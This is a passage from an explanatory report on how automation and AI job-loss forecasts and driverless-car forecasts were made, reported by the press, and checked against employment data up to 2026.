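PwC's next two reports added dates and then estimates of new jobs. *Will robots really steal our jobs?*, published in February 2018, covered more than 200,000 workers in 29 countries and divided the coming decades into three waves of automation. It put about 3 per cent of jobs at high risk by the early 2020s, when algorithms would take over simple calculations and the analysis of structured data. The share rose to 20 per cent by the late 2020s, with more automation of clerical work and warehouses, and to 30 per cent by the mid-2030s, once machines could drive and do physical work in changing surroundings. PwC wrote that the timings were very uncertain and that the estimates mainly reflected what was technically feasible. A reader could still easily mistake the rising percentages for a forecast of job losses.

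PwC's *What will be the net impact of AI and related technologies* (2018), published in July, gave an actual forecast of employment in Britain up to 2037. PwC multiplied the earlier 30 per cent by two thirds to allow for economic, legal and organisational barriers, which left 20 per cent of existing jobs, or 7.0 million, for machines to displace. To estimate new jobs, it took an earlier PwC forecast of how much AI would add to the economy and extended it to 2037. It calculated that AI would account for 46 per cent of the growth in British output over the period. It then assumed that jobs would rise by the same percentage as the extra output, which was also about 20 per cent, or 7.2 million jobs. The net effect was a gain of about 0.2 million.

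The balance between jobs gained and lost depends on the assumptions. PwC called the two-thirds factor reasonable but acknowledged that the right value was uncertain. A factor of one half would give a net gain of nearly two million jobs, and four fifths would give a net loss of more than a million. PwC also published optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, which differed by well over a million jobs in wholesale and retail alone. MIT Technology Review described the central difference of 0.2 million as virtually negligible and advised readers to be very skeptical of results like these.

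The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, published its worldwide estimates in *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* in 2017. *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a critical review by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, describes the method. McKinsey's researchers divided about 800 occupations into 2,000 activities and judged each activity, as people currently perform it, against 18 capabilities. They assumed that jobs would fall in proportion to the hours automated, so automating 10 per cent of an occupation's hours would displace 10 per cent of its jobs. Applied to the invented office, this rule gives four jobs lost.

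McKinsey also modelled how quickly employers would adopt the technology, which the OECD papers did not do. It estimated that by 2030 automation would displace 400 million jobs worldwide in its middle scenario and 800 million in its fastest, before counting new jobs. The commonly quoted range of 400 to 800 million therefore leaves out the slow scenario. McKinsey estimated that 555 to 890 million jobs would be gained. Combining the extremes of the two ranges gives anything from a net loss of 245 million jobs to a net gain of 490 million.

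The proportional rule, which converts saved hours directly into lost jobs, ignores what employers do with those hours. American Action Forum cites the economist James Bessen's account of cash machines, which cut the number of tellers in an average urban bank branch from about 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and demand for tellers increased. The proportional rule would have counted only the jobs lost in each branch. McKinsey therefore needed a separate estimate of jobs gained, and the net result depends on that estimate as much as on the technology.

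McKinsey's figures also differed because they measured different things. According to GeekWire, McKinsey estimated that as many as 38.6 million Americans might have to change occupation or learn new skills by 2030, though many of them might never be unemployed. American Action Forum gives McKinsey's estimate of American jobs lost as 16 to 54 million. Earlier in 2017, McKinsey had estimated that technology could entirely replace fewer than 5 per cent of jobs.

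### Employers' expectations and analysts' forecasts

For *The Future of Jobs* (2016), the World Economic Forum surveyed heads of personnel at large companies, rather than engineers, about the jobs they expected to add and cut between 2015 and 2020. Their answers covered all the changes they expected in their business, including automation, so only part of the forecast net loss of 5.1 million jobs in 15 countries was due to automation.

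Two later reports forecast a net gain in jobs instead of a net loss. In 2018 the Forum expected 75 million jobs to disappear and 133 million to appear by 2022, and in 2020 it expected 85 million to disappear and 97 million to appear by 2025. The Forum extrapolated from companies' answers to far more workers than the surveys covered, and the countries differed between reports. The change from a net loss of 5 million to a net gain of 58 million therefore does not measure how much employers' views had changed. Managers know their own plans for the next few years better than an outside engineer does, but they may not foresee which companies will compete with theirs.

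Forrester's forecasts for the United States also covered both job losses and gains. MIT Technology Review's list of forecasts gives Forrester's figures as 13.9 million jobs lost and 3.1 million created for 2018, 24.2 million lost and 13.6 million created for 2025, and 24.7 million lost and 14.9 million created for 2027. The net loss is about ten million each time, although the first and last dates are nine years apart. For 2021 the list gives only 9.1 million lost, fewer than for 2018. The entries evidently come from separate forecasts, and anyone who read them as a single series would conclude that millions of lost jobs would return between 2018 and 2021. Forrester sells its research, so most people probably saw the totals without the method.

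| Report | What it counted | Data | By when | Gross or net | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | Jobs with a score of 70% or more, 21 countries | Oxford scores and PIAAC | No date | Potential only | 9% |
| PwC, March 2017 | Jobs with a score of 70% or more, Britain and US | Oxford scores and PIAAC | Early 2030s | Potential only | 30% and 38% |
| McKinsey, 2017 | Jobs equivalent to automated hours, worldwide | Activities within occupations, adoption scenarios | 2030 | Gross, with gains listed separately | 400 to 800 million lost, 555 to 890 million gained |
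| Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018 | Jobs with a score above 70%, 32 countries | Oxford expert assessment and PIAAC | No date | Potential only | 14% |
| PwC, July 2018 | Existing jobs displaced and new jobs, Britain | Scaled-down potential and a growth model | 2037 | Both | 7.0 million lost, 7.2 million gained |
| Forrester | Jobs destroyed and created, US | The firm's own forecasts | 2027 | Both | 24.7 million lost, 14.9 million created |
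| World Economic Forum, 2016 | Expected changes in jobs, 15 countries | Survey of large employers | 2020 | Both | 7.1 million lost, 2 million created |
| World Economic Forum, 2018 | Expected changes in jobs | Survey of large employers, scaled up | 2022 | Both | 75 million lost, 133 million created |
| World Economic Forum, 2020 | Expected changes in jobs | Survey of large employers, scaled up | 2025 | Both | 85 million lost, 97 million created |

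### What the headlines kept

To their credit, the consultancies often made their conditions easy to find. On the first page of its 2017 article, PwC wrote that "up to 30%" of British jobs "could potentially be at high risk", that perhaps not all of them would be automated, and that the net effect on employment was unclear. Later sections covered the obstacles to automation and new jobs. McKinsey mentioned job gains in the title of its report.

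Headline writers mostly kept the number and dropped the qualifications. Sharecast's *Robots to replace 30% of UK jobs over next two decades* presented potential automation as a forecast, although the article opened with "up to" and "could". Meakin (2017) likewise opened *The Robots Are Coming for a Third of U.K. Jobs, PwC Says* by writing that the jobs "could face automation" and that technology would create new roles. The newspapers' wording was similar to PwC's, which had used a title about robots stealing jobs for its own article.

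The figure changed further when Joblift, a job-search site, used it in an analysis reported by the trade site Consultancy.uk in *Artificial Intelligence may only replace 19% of the jobs it takes* (2017). Joblift applied PwC's 30 per cent to a growing British workforce and got 13.4 million jobs at risk by 2031. From the number of vacancies dealing directly with AI and automation, it projected 2.5 million new jobs over 15 years, or 19 per cent of the jobs at risk. The headline describes all the jobs at risk as jobs that AI "takes". The comparison is also unfair to PwC, which expected most new jobs to come from extra spending on services such as health care, not from AI work.

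Headlines presented the OECD's 14 per cent estimate as both bad and good news. Robotics and Automation News' *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs* (2018) presented the losses as certain, although the article quoted Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's employment director, on the "considerable uncertainty" of the estimates. IZA World of Labor, the research site of a German labour institute, treated the same paper as good news in *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). The estimate was lower than Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent but higher than the OECD's own previous figure of 9 per cent. MIT Technology Review's headline, preserved in the blog post *From MIT Technology Review on 4-2-2018* (2018), was that only "14 percent of the world" had to worry, although the paper covered 32 mostly rich countries.

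The totals also depended on the level of risk a writer chose to count. IZA World of Labor gave 66 million workers in highly automatable jobs. A press article reposted by the blog beSpacific added the 32 per cent of jobs with an estimated automation risk between 50 and 70 per cent, and reached 210 million jobs "at risk". Both numbers follow from the paper, but the larger one includes many jobs that Nedelkoska and Quintini expected to change rather than disappear.

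Journalists were not the only ones to make mistakes of this kind. The American Action Forum wrote a review to warn policymakers about such figures, but it summarised the studies as suggesting that the number of jobs would fall by 9 to 47 per cent. Neither Frey and Osborne nor Arntz and colleagues had estimated a fall in the number of jobs.

### Eighteen rows in one table

In January 2018, MIT Technology Review listed these forecasts side by side. The list has 18 rows from 12 sources, and only six rows give both jobs destroyed and jobs created. The magazine converted the OECD's 9 per cent into 13,594,320 American jobs, with no date, and PwC's 38 per cent into 58,164,320 by 2030. Neither estimate was as precise as those figures imply. Both measure technical potential, using the same survey and the same Oxford scores, but in the list they look like rival predictions of job losses.

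The magazine fairly concluded that nobody knew how many jobs would be lost, because most of the sources either had not tried to estimate losses or could do so only by guessing how fast employers would adopt the technology. The table is much weaker evidence that experts disagreed about the technology itself, since much of the spread in its figures comes from differences in what the sources counted.

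## Did the job-loss forecasts come true?

The mass job losses in the headlines had not happened by late 2026. American employment rose from 147.7 million jobs in 2013, the year of Frey and Osborne's paper, to 170.0 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is strong evidence against forecasts that the workforce would shrink by dates that have now passed. It is much weaker evidence against the best-known figures, most of which were not forecasts of job losses.

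### What would count as a test

The 47, 9 and 14 per cent figures were estimates of the share of jobs that could technically be automated. Employment could rise without contradicting them, because people may still do jobs that machines could do. Only the 47 per cent estimate came with a timescale, "perhaps a decade or two" from 2013, which means some time between 2023 and 2033.

Economists have mostly tested the forecasts by checking whether jobs with high scores grew more slowly than jobs with low ones. This is easier than determining, occupation by occupation, whether machines can now do the work. Coelli and Borland argue that the test is fair to Frey and Osborne. If technology strongly affects employment, and the scores correctly rank occupations by their exposure to it, the scores should explain at least some of the difference in growth. They need not explain most of it, because demand,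 trade and demography matter too.

Such a test can only assess the ranking of occupations. Slow growth in high-scoring occupations would not show that 47 per cent was the right share, because that share depends on where Frey and Osborne put the cut-off.

Several of the forecasts are for years that have not yet arrived. Forrester's last set of figures is for 2027, McKinsey's worldwide forecast is for 2030, and PwC's estimates run to the mid-2030s and, for Britain, to 2037.

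### The forecasts already due

Forrester's forecasts are the easiest to check because they cover one country and name a year. Its figures for 2018 in MIT Technology Review's list amount to a net loss of 10.8 million American jobs. Employment instead grew every year from 2011 to 2019, and in 2018 it was 7.4 million higher than in 2015. Automation could still have removed many jobs if other parts of the economy made up the loss. But the forecast was almost certainly much too high. If Forrester was counting from 2015, other causes would have had to add about 18 million jobs in three years for it to be right, and the whole economy gained only 21 million in the nine years from 2010 to 2019.

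The list gives Forrester's forecast for 2021 as 9.1 million jobs lost, but the pandemic makes it nearly impossible to test. American employment fell by 9.3 million, from 162.8 million in 2019 to 153.5 million in 2020. The fall was close to Forrester's number, but Covid-19 caused it. By 2022 employment had reached 164.4 million, more than before the pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with a large and lasting loss of jobs to automation.

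In 2016 the World Economic Forum forecast a net loss of 5.1 million jobs in 15 countries by 2020. How accurate that forecast looks also depends on the year used to judge it. The United States, the largest economy of the 15, had 153.5 million jobs in 2015, 9.3 million more in 2019, and 153.5 million again in 2020. For that country, the forecast of a loss looks wrong in 2019 but reasonable in 2020. The fairer year is 2019, because the employers the Forum surveyed were describing their plans and could not have known about the pandemic.

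| Forecast | Due | Jobs lost and created | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, US | 2018 | 13.9 million lost, 3.1 million created | Employment 7.4 million higher than in 2015 |
| World Economic Forum (2016), 15 countries | 2020 | 7.1 million lost, 2 million created | US employment up 9.3 million by 2019, then back to its 2015 level in 2020 |
| Forrester, US | 2021 | 9.1 million lost | Employment 4.5 million below 2019, but above it a year later |
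| Thomas Frey, worldwide | 2022 | 1 billion lost | Nothing on this scale |
| World Economic Forum (2018) | 2022 | 75 million lost, 133 million created | US employment 3.5 million higher than in 2018; gross figures unverifiable |
| Forrester, US | 2025 | 24.2 million lost, 13.6 million created | Employment 16.5 million higher in 2024 than in 2015 |
| World Economic Forum (2020) | 2025 | 85 million lost, 97 million created | US employment up 16.5 million from 2020 to 2024, more than half of it recovery from the pandemic |

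The Forum's later forecasts of a net gain in jobs were right about the direction, at least for the United States, but a gain is easy to predict when the population is growing. Nobody can check the gross figures, because official statistics do not count jobs "lost" and "created" in the Forum's sense.

### Did the riskier occupations do worse?

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's risk scores for 701 American occupations with official employment figures for 2013 and 2018, giving more weight to larger occupations. Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 per cent over the five years, compared with 10.9 per cent in the rest. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 15 times in 100. The relationship was clearer when they used the full range of scores instead of splitting occupations into two groups.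 Expected growth fell from 13.0 per cent for an occupation with a score of 0 to 6.4 per cent for one with a score of 1. Even so, the scores accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in growth between occupations.

Coelli and Borland then added an older way of sorting jobs, by whether the work is routine and whether it is mental or manual. Routine office and sales jobs had grown by only about 1 per cent, while the other three groups had grown by 11 or 12 per cent. Once they allowed for this, the effect of the Oxford scores shrank by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The scores therefore added no clear information about job growth over these five years beyond what the older categories provided. Frey and Osborne had argued that the older approach was inadequate because computers were moving beyond routine tasks.

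The largest miss was personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people at home. Frey and Osborne rated the job at high risk of automation, but the number of aides nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to more than two million. However, five years is a short test for a study that allowed a decade or two for automation, and some of the technology behind the high scores, such as driverless trucks, was not yet in general use.

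Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, found that employment in 21 OECD countries grew by 6 per cent in high-risk occupations and by 18 per cent in low-risk ones between 2012 and 2019. They used the OECD's own risk estimates, which had produced the 14 per cent figure, rather than Frey and Osborne's scores. "High risk" here means the riskier half of 38 broad occupational groups, a much wider category than jobs with a score above 70 per cent.

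Total employment grew in all 21 countries. According to the OECD's brief on the study, employment growth after 2012 was no slower in countries that had more jobs at risk that year, or in countries that installed more robots. One reason may be that automation made goods cheaper and so raised demand for them, though the OECD says this theory needs more research.

The OECD concluded that its estimates had predicted job growth by occupation well. This was true on average, but there were large exceptions. Food preparation assistants were the riskiest group, with half of their jobs at high risk, yet they grew faster than every group except computing professionals. The groups that shrank included printing workers, metalworkers, sales staff and miscellaneous clerical workers, who had the steepest fall at 13.5 per cent. Unlike Coelli and Borland, the OECD did not check whether its scores explained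 anything that routine work did not, so the two results are compatible.

Handel (2022), in an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, examined 27 occupations that widely read works on automation had cited as losing jobs to robots and AI, now or in the future, rather than the scores. Handel compared their growth between 2008 and 2018, when modern AI was spreading, with their growth in the previous decade, and added the Bureau's projections to 2029.

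| Occupation | Change 1999–2009 | Change 2008–18 | Projected change 2019–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | +10.5% | +6.6% | +3.7% |
| Heavy truck drivers | −0.5% | +8.9% | +1.5% |
| Fast food and counter workers | +35.1% | +29.7% | +11.4% |
| Personal financial advisers | +86.9% | +30.4% | +4.4% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193.3% | +49.4% | +20.0% |
| Customer service representatives | +22.7% | +32.0% | −2.0% |
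| Paralegals and legal assistants | +40.3% | +13.7% | +10.4% |
| Cashiers | +8.8% | +2.8% | −7.4% |
| Journalists | −19.6% | −28.3% | −11.2% |
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −41.3% | −9.4% |
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −50.9% | −14.2% |

The 27 occupations accounted for about a fifth of American jobs in both 2008 and 2019. Those that earlier computers had mostly not affected, such as truck drivers, cleaners and fast-food workers, grew by 13.9 per cent between 2008 and 2018, twice the rate for all jobs. The number of telemarketers, programmers and journalists fell faster than before, but all three occupations had been shrinking since at least 1999. Handel therefore found little support for the idea that AI had caused a break in the trend.

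This is good evidence about the decade to 2018, with two reservations. Handel treated the 47 per cent as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would disappear within two decades, which Frey and Osborne never made. The last column also contains projections, which assume that technology will change jobs at about its past pace. The Bureau's earlier projections for 2018 were close for the 27 occupations as a whole, at 7.8 per cent growth against an actual 7.5, but badly wrong for some of them. For example, it had expected the number of programmers to fall by 3 per cent and the number of telemarketers by 11. Frey and Osborne had complained that the Bureau's projections lagged behind technology, and their complaint was fair for these two occupations.

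The most dismissive verdict came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose supporters include technology companies. ITIF's *Oops*, published in September 2022, noted that the American economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013. By the end of 2021, the number of insurance underwriters, ranked among the occupations most at risk in the Oxford study, had risen by 16.4 per cent, while the number of recreational therapists, ranked the safest, had fallen by 8.9 per cent. Two occupations out of 702 prove very little. ITIF also described the study as a forecast that technology would probably eliminate 47 per cent of jobs. Its most useful figure is the 0.26 correlation between the risk scores and job losses, which is weak but in the direction Frey and Osborne's ranking implies, and close to what Coelli and Borland had found. ITIF has an obvious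 interest in calming fears about technology, and has also published an article titled "All Automation Is Good Automation".

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a newer comparison by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bankers Association, extends the record to 2024. It found that between 2019 and 2024 employment fell by an average of 3 per cent in occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated high risk and 6 per cent in those rated moderate risk, and rose by an average of 8 per cent in those rated low risk. The economists could use only 70 occupations and gave each the same weight, so dredge operators count as much as telemarketers in the high-risk average. That average covers 36 occupations, including fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131 per cent. Without fashion models, it would be about −6 per cent, the same as for moderate risk.

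The pandemic also complicates this comparison, because Broady and colleagues start from 2019 and so include the job losses of 2020, which had little to do with automation. In the 35 occupations least suited to generative AI, most of them manual, employment fell by 9.5 per cent in a single year and had not quite recovered by 2024.

### Frey and Osborne's second look

Frey and Osborne returned to the subject in a 2023 working paper, after ChatGPT had made fluent machine-written text available to everyone. Meyer (2023) spoke to Frey and described the paper in a *Fortune* article, *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*. Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated how soon automation would affect employment, and concluded that the three bottlenecks from 2013 still held. They expected generative AI to remove many jobs done entirely on a screen or by telephone, with telemarketing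 as the main example. They expected in-person work to become more valuable, because language models have no bodies and people who could win trust face to face would stand out when everyone's letters were equally polished.

They also thought that AI would more often simplify jobs than remove them. Simpler work lets less skilled people in, which increases competition and can lower wages, as happened to taxi drivers when Uber arrived. A count of jobs would not detect this harm, which differs from the job losses that the 47 per cent figure had suggested. They declined to give a new headline figure. Frey told Meyer that generative AI "still requires a human in the loop", but that the bottlenecks would not last indefinitely.

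Parts of this soon became outdated. Broady and colleagues revisited the same three bottlenecks in 2026 and argued that each had narrowed. Language models had scored 82 per cent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with an average of 56 per cent for people, and robots had learned to pick up an object after dropping it. These results don't show that machines can do a day's work in a hospital or a sales office. The evidence from programming is more direct. Spotify had announced that most of its developers no longer needed to write code and only reviewed what AI produced. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, estimated from its usage data that nearly 75 per cent of programming tasks were automatable. Developers still review the code, but one reviewer may be able to handle work that once needed several programmers.

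### From roofs and kitchens to writing and calls

In Frey and Osborne's breakdown by industry, hotels and restaurants were the most exposed and the information industry the least. Estimates based on generative AI almost reverse this ranking. Tomlinson and colleagues, whose scores Broady and colleagues used, analysed 200,000 conversations between Americans and Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in 2024. They scored each occupation by which of its work activities people used Copilot for, how often Copilot completed them and how much of each activity it could cover. The highest scores, a little under 0.5, went to jobs based on writing, translating, selling and answering questions. Jobs that involve operating machinery or working physically with people scored close to zero.

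| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's score | Copilot score | Employment change, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 | −51% |
| Switchboard operators | 0.96 | 0.35 | −47% |
| Proofreaders | 0.84 | 0.38 | −33% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 0.44 | −7% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 0.49 | −9% |
| Editors | 0.06 | 0.37 | −1% |
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.45 | +4% |
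| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 0.02 | −8% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Cement masons | 0.94 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Forklift and industrial truck operators | 0.93 | 0.01 | +28% |

The 2013 ranking looks right about routine office and telephone work. Telemarketers, switchboard operators and proofreaders had high scores then and still do, and they have lost a third to a half of their jobs in five years. The ranking also looks broadly right about health care and the supervision of people, which it rated safe and which have mostly grown. The fall in telemarketing jobs doesn't show that it was right about the cause, though, because the number of telemarketers had already fallen by more than a third between 1999 and 2009, before any of the technology that Frey and Osborne were writing about.

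Frey and Osborne's ranking went wrong at both ends for other kinds of work. It put writers and editors among the safest occupations and many manual jobs among the riskiest. Writers now have one of the highest Copilot scores, and roofers and cement masons have some of the lowest. So far the reversal is in estimated exposure more than in employment, as the number of writers has risen slightly. The estimates for manual jobs may also change again, because chatbot conversations don't show what robots or driverless vehicles could do.

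Projections have moved in the same direction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects total employment to grow by 3.1 per cent between 2024 and 2034. It expects jobs in transport and moving goods to grow by 4.1 per cent and jobs in preparing and serving food by 3.5 per cent, while office and administrative jobs fall by 3.9 per cent, or 762,000, and sales jobs by 2.0 per cent. The Bureau names AI as one reason for weaker demand for customer service staff, secretaries and paralegals, but says its methods cannot account for rapid change.

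Two of Handel's 27 examples show how quickly such projections can go out of date. Interpreters and translators had been one of the fastest-growing occupations on his list, and the Bureau expected their number to grow from 77,400 in 2019 to 92,900 in 2029, but in 2024 it was 75,300. The Bureau expected customer service to lose 59,000 jobs over the decade, but the occupation lost about 205,000 in the first five years, while total employment rose by 4 per cent. AI was not necessarily responsible for either fall, since companies also move such work abroad.

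### Employment since ChatGPT

In nearly four years of data since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, economists have found little sign that AI has reduced employment nationwide. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, written with the Budget Lab at Yale, found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable over the first 33 months. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, found that unemployment rose between 2022 and 2026 by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 for the least exposed fifth. If AI had been putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen more among the most exposed workers.

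Young workers are the exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022, while in the other three it grew by about 10 per cent. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is now 19 per cent below what it would be if it had kept pace with the other three. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

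The study found no comparable gap among experienced workers in the same occupations. The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from firing more of them. It was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. In jobs where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and they describe the limits of their evidence. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap narrows when they allow for the education each occupation requires, which could mean that something other than AI is hurting graduates or that AI hurts them because they do educated work. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents big firms, than in national surveys.

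The timing also makes the decline harder to attribute to AI. SIEPR cites two papers that date the fall in hiring in exposed occupations to the eight months between March 2022, when the US central bank began to raise interest rates, and the release of ChatGPT. Chatbots could do far less in 2022 than they can now. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their study, the decline among young workers became notable only from 2024. An effect that starts in 2024 is easier to attribute to AI, because by then the models were better and many more firms were using them. Interest rates have also become a less convincing explanation, since the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

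European researchers have found a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the French central bank, reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as others. The ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) introduced an early indicator for Germany and found that employment was falling among career starters in exposed occupations, while overall employment was stable. In Denmark, however, researchers who linked workers' use of AI to employment records found that it had changed their tasks but not their jobs, hours or earnings.

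Most firms are at an early stage of using AI. According to SIEPR, about 20 per cent of American firms use it, by the most conservative survey, and only 5 per cent report any effect on employment, with gains as common as losses. Some companies have blamed AI for layoffs that probably had other causes, such as hiring too many people during the pandemic or needing cash to invest in AI. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years earlier, and nobody has worked out how much of that rise is due to AI.

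## Where did the driverless-car dates come from, and were they met?

Consultancies and think tanks modelled how fast driverless cars would spread, usually up to 2030. Carmakers and technology companies announced when they would sell or operate driverless cars, usually within five years. The companies missed nearly every date that has passed. The year 2030 is still four years away, but in late 2026 driverless cars account for fewer than one in 10,000 of the miles Americans travel by car. People can, however, hail a driverless taxi in parts of 15 American cities, which is more than some critics expected by now.

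Forecasters had been giving dates for automated driving for decades. Agrawal and colleagues found six forecasts made between 1967 and 1997, all for automated highways, where equipment in the road would help control the cars. The forecasters expected working technology within about 10 years and commercial use in 24 to 35 years. After 2010, the typical forecast put commercial availability only about six years away.

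### Two forecasts for 2030

McKinsey's *Automotive revolution* (January 2016) forecast that up to 15 per cent of new cars sold worldwide in 2030 could be fully autonomous, "once technological and regulatory issues have been resolved". McKinsey was referring to cars that need no driver at any point in a trip, and it thought companies were unlikely to sell any before 2020.

McKinsey did not say how likely engineers and regulators were to settle those issues in time. If the issues remain open in 2030, McKinsey can fairly say that its condition was never met, so the forecast is hard to refute and of little use for planning. The 15 per cent figure also came from what McKinsey called a "progressive scenario", in which about another half of new cars would be highly autonomous. Its high-disruption scenario assumed quick regulators, comprehensive technical solutions and enthusiastic buyers, while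 its low-disruption scenario assumed gradual regulation, incomplete technology and limited demand. Yet in the introduction McKinsey describes the forecasts as a projection of "the more probable assumptions". A carmaker reading the report could have taken 15 per cent as either the likely outcome or the optimistic one.

A percentage of new-car sales represents far fewer cars than the same percentage of all cars on the road. If 15 per cent of cars sold in the United States in 2030 were driverless, that would be about 2.4 million cars, or 1 per cent of those on the road. If the share of sales had risen steadily from zero in 2020, driverless cars would make up about 5 per cent of cars on the road by the end of 2030.

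In May 2017, Arbib and Seba went much further in *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, written for RethinkX, a think tank they had founded to study technological disruption. They forecast that by 2030, "within 10 years of regulatory approval of autonomous vehicles", 95 per cent of American passenger miles would be in on-demand, driverless electric cars owned by fleets.

Arbib and Seba reasoned that a private car stands idle most of the day, but a fleet car could work ten times as much and last 500,000 miles, spreading its price over many more trips. They calculated that by 2021 a ride would cost a quarter to half as much per mile as running a car the household already owned. Once regulators approved driverless cars, they expected ride-hailing companies to compete fiercely for customers, and people to try the service, like it and give up their cars. The number of passenger vehicles in the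 country would fall from 247 million to 44 million, and manufacturers would build 70 per cent fewer each year.

The 2030 forecast gives both a fixed year and a limit of ten years after approval, which agree only if approval came by 2020. The United States has no single approval date because states write most of the rules. California's regulators first allowed companies to charge for driverless rides in parts of the San Francisco area in 2021 and 2022. Counting from those years moves the deadline to 2031 or 2032. The cost forecast has already failed, because nobody was selling driverless rides near the predicted prices in 2021. Litman, a transport analyst at the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada, still expects driverless taxis to cost more per mile than a private car, though less than a taxi with a driver.

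### What the trade press left out

McKinsey's conditions disappeared quickly. Gardner Web's *Study*, an article for manufacturers, carried the headline "Driverless Cars Will Capture 15% of Global Market by 2030". The text repeated "will" and mentioned neither the unresolved issues nor the scenario. Yet the same article said electric cars "could" take from 10 to 50 per cent of sales. McKinsey had given a range for electric cars but a single number for driverless ones, and it is easier to drop "up to" than half of a range.

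The same site covered the RethinkX forecast in a similar way. Gardner Web's *Will Automated Shuttles Handle 95% of U.S. Travel by 2030?* put the claim as a question in the headline but stated it flatly in the first line, without mentioning regulatory approval. Arbib and Seba had already written "will", so the journalist had less caution to remove this time. The article also quoted Gilles Normand of Renault, who expected worldwide demand for private cars to grow for decades. But he accepted that private ownership would shrink in Europe and the United States and thought emerging markets would make up for it, so he disagreed with the forecast more about the world market than about the American one.

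### How long it takes to replace 247 million cars

Arbib and Seba put the American passenger fleet at 247 million vehicles. Americans bought about 17 million new cars and light trucks a year in the late 2010s, and about 16 million a year in 2024 and 2025. Replacing the whole fleet would take 14.5 years at the higher rate and 15.4 at the lower, or nearly 18 at roughly the 2022 level of 14 million a year. Even if every car sold from the day of approval had been driverless, sales would have replaced only about two thirds of the fleet in ten years.

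Driverless cars' share of miles would grow faster than their share of the fleet, because people drive new cars more. By Litman's figures, vehicles more than ten years old make up about half of a fleet but only 20 per cent of its mileage. Even if every car sold from the first day were driverless, driverless cars could therefore account for about 80 per cent of miles after ten years, still short of 95 per cent.

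Arbib and Seba avoid this limit by assuming that most of the fleet is never replaced. Of their 44 million vehicles in 2030, 40 per cent are old petrol cars in private hands, which cover only 5 per cent of passenger miles. The other 26 million are driverless. Americans buy that many new vehicles in less than two years, so production could keep up. The forecast depends on whether 26 million cars could cover the remaining 95 per cent of passenger miles.

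Arbib and Seba of RethinkX expected Americans to travel 6 trillion passenger miles in 2030, 95 per cent of them (5.7 trillion) in driverless cars. Each driverless car would have to provide about 216,000 passenger miles a year, or nearly 600 a day. It would therefore have to drive about 300 miles a day with an average of two people aboard, or about 400 with an average of 1.5. Arbib and Seba expected the cars to have passengers 40 per cent of the time, a little under ten hours a day, so they would need to average 30 to 40 miles an hour while occupied. That is possible on open roads but fast for a city, where Arbib and Seba expected adoption to start.

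FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Waymo's cars covered about 6 million driverless miles a week in November 2026, and that Waymo's recall filings that month listed 4,488 vehicles. That is about 190 miles a day for each car. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that riders were aboard for only 52 per cent of the miles in California in the third quarter. If the same holds elsewhere, each car carries someone for about 100 miles a day, a quarter to a third of what the forecast requires.

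At Waymo's rate, the country would need about 80 to 105 million driverless cars instead of 26 million. This estimate is rough, because some of the recalled vehicles may not be in daily service and a larger network could keep its cars busier. Even 105 million cars would be fewer than half of today's fleet, so Arbib and Seba were right that sharing reduces the number of cars a country needs. But somebody would have to build and pay for many more than 26 million.

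Sharing also depends on households giving up their own cars. Litman expects many people in dense cities to do so, but few in the suburbs and countryside, where waits are longer and most Americans live. Arbib and Seba thought only people in the most rural areas would keep their own cars.

### Promises with a company's name on them

Companies attached dates to their own products, which makes their promises easier to check. Ford planned to have a driverless vehicle in ride services in 2021, but only within a defined area. It later announced a smaller service for 2022 in Austin, Texas, with the ride-hailing company Lyft and the Ford-backed developer Argo AI. In October 2022, Ford gave up developing full self-driving cars and took a $2.7 billion charge.

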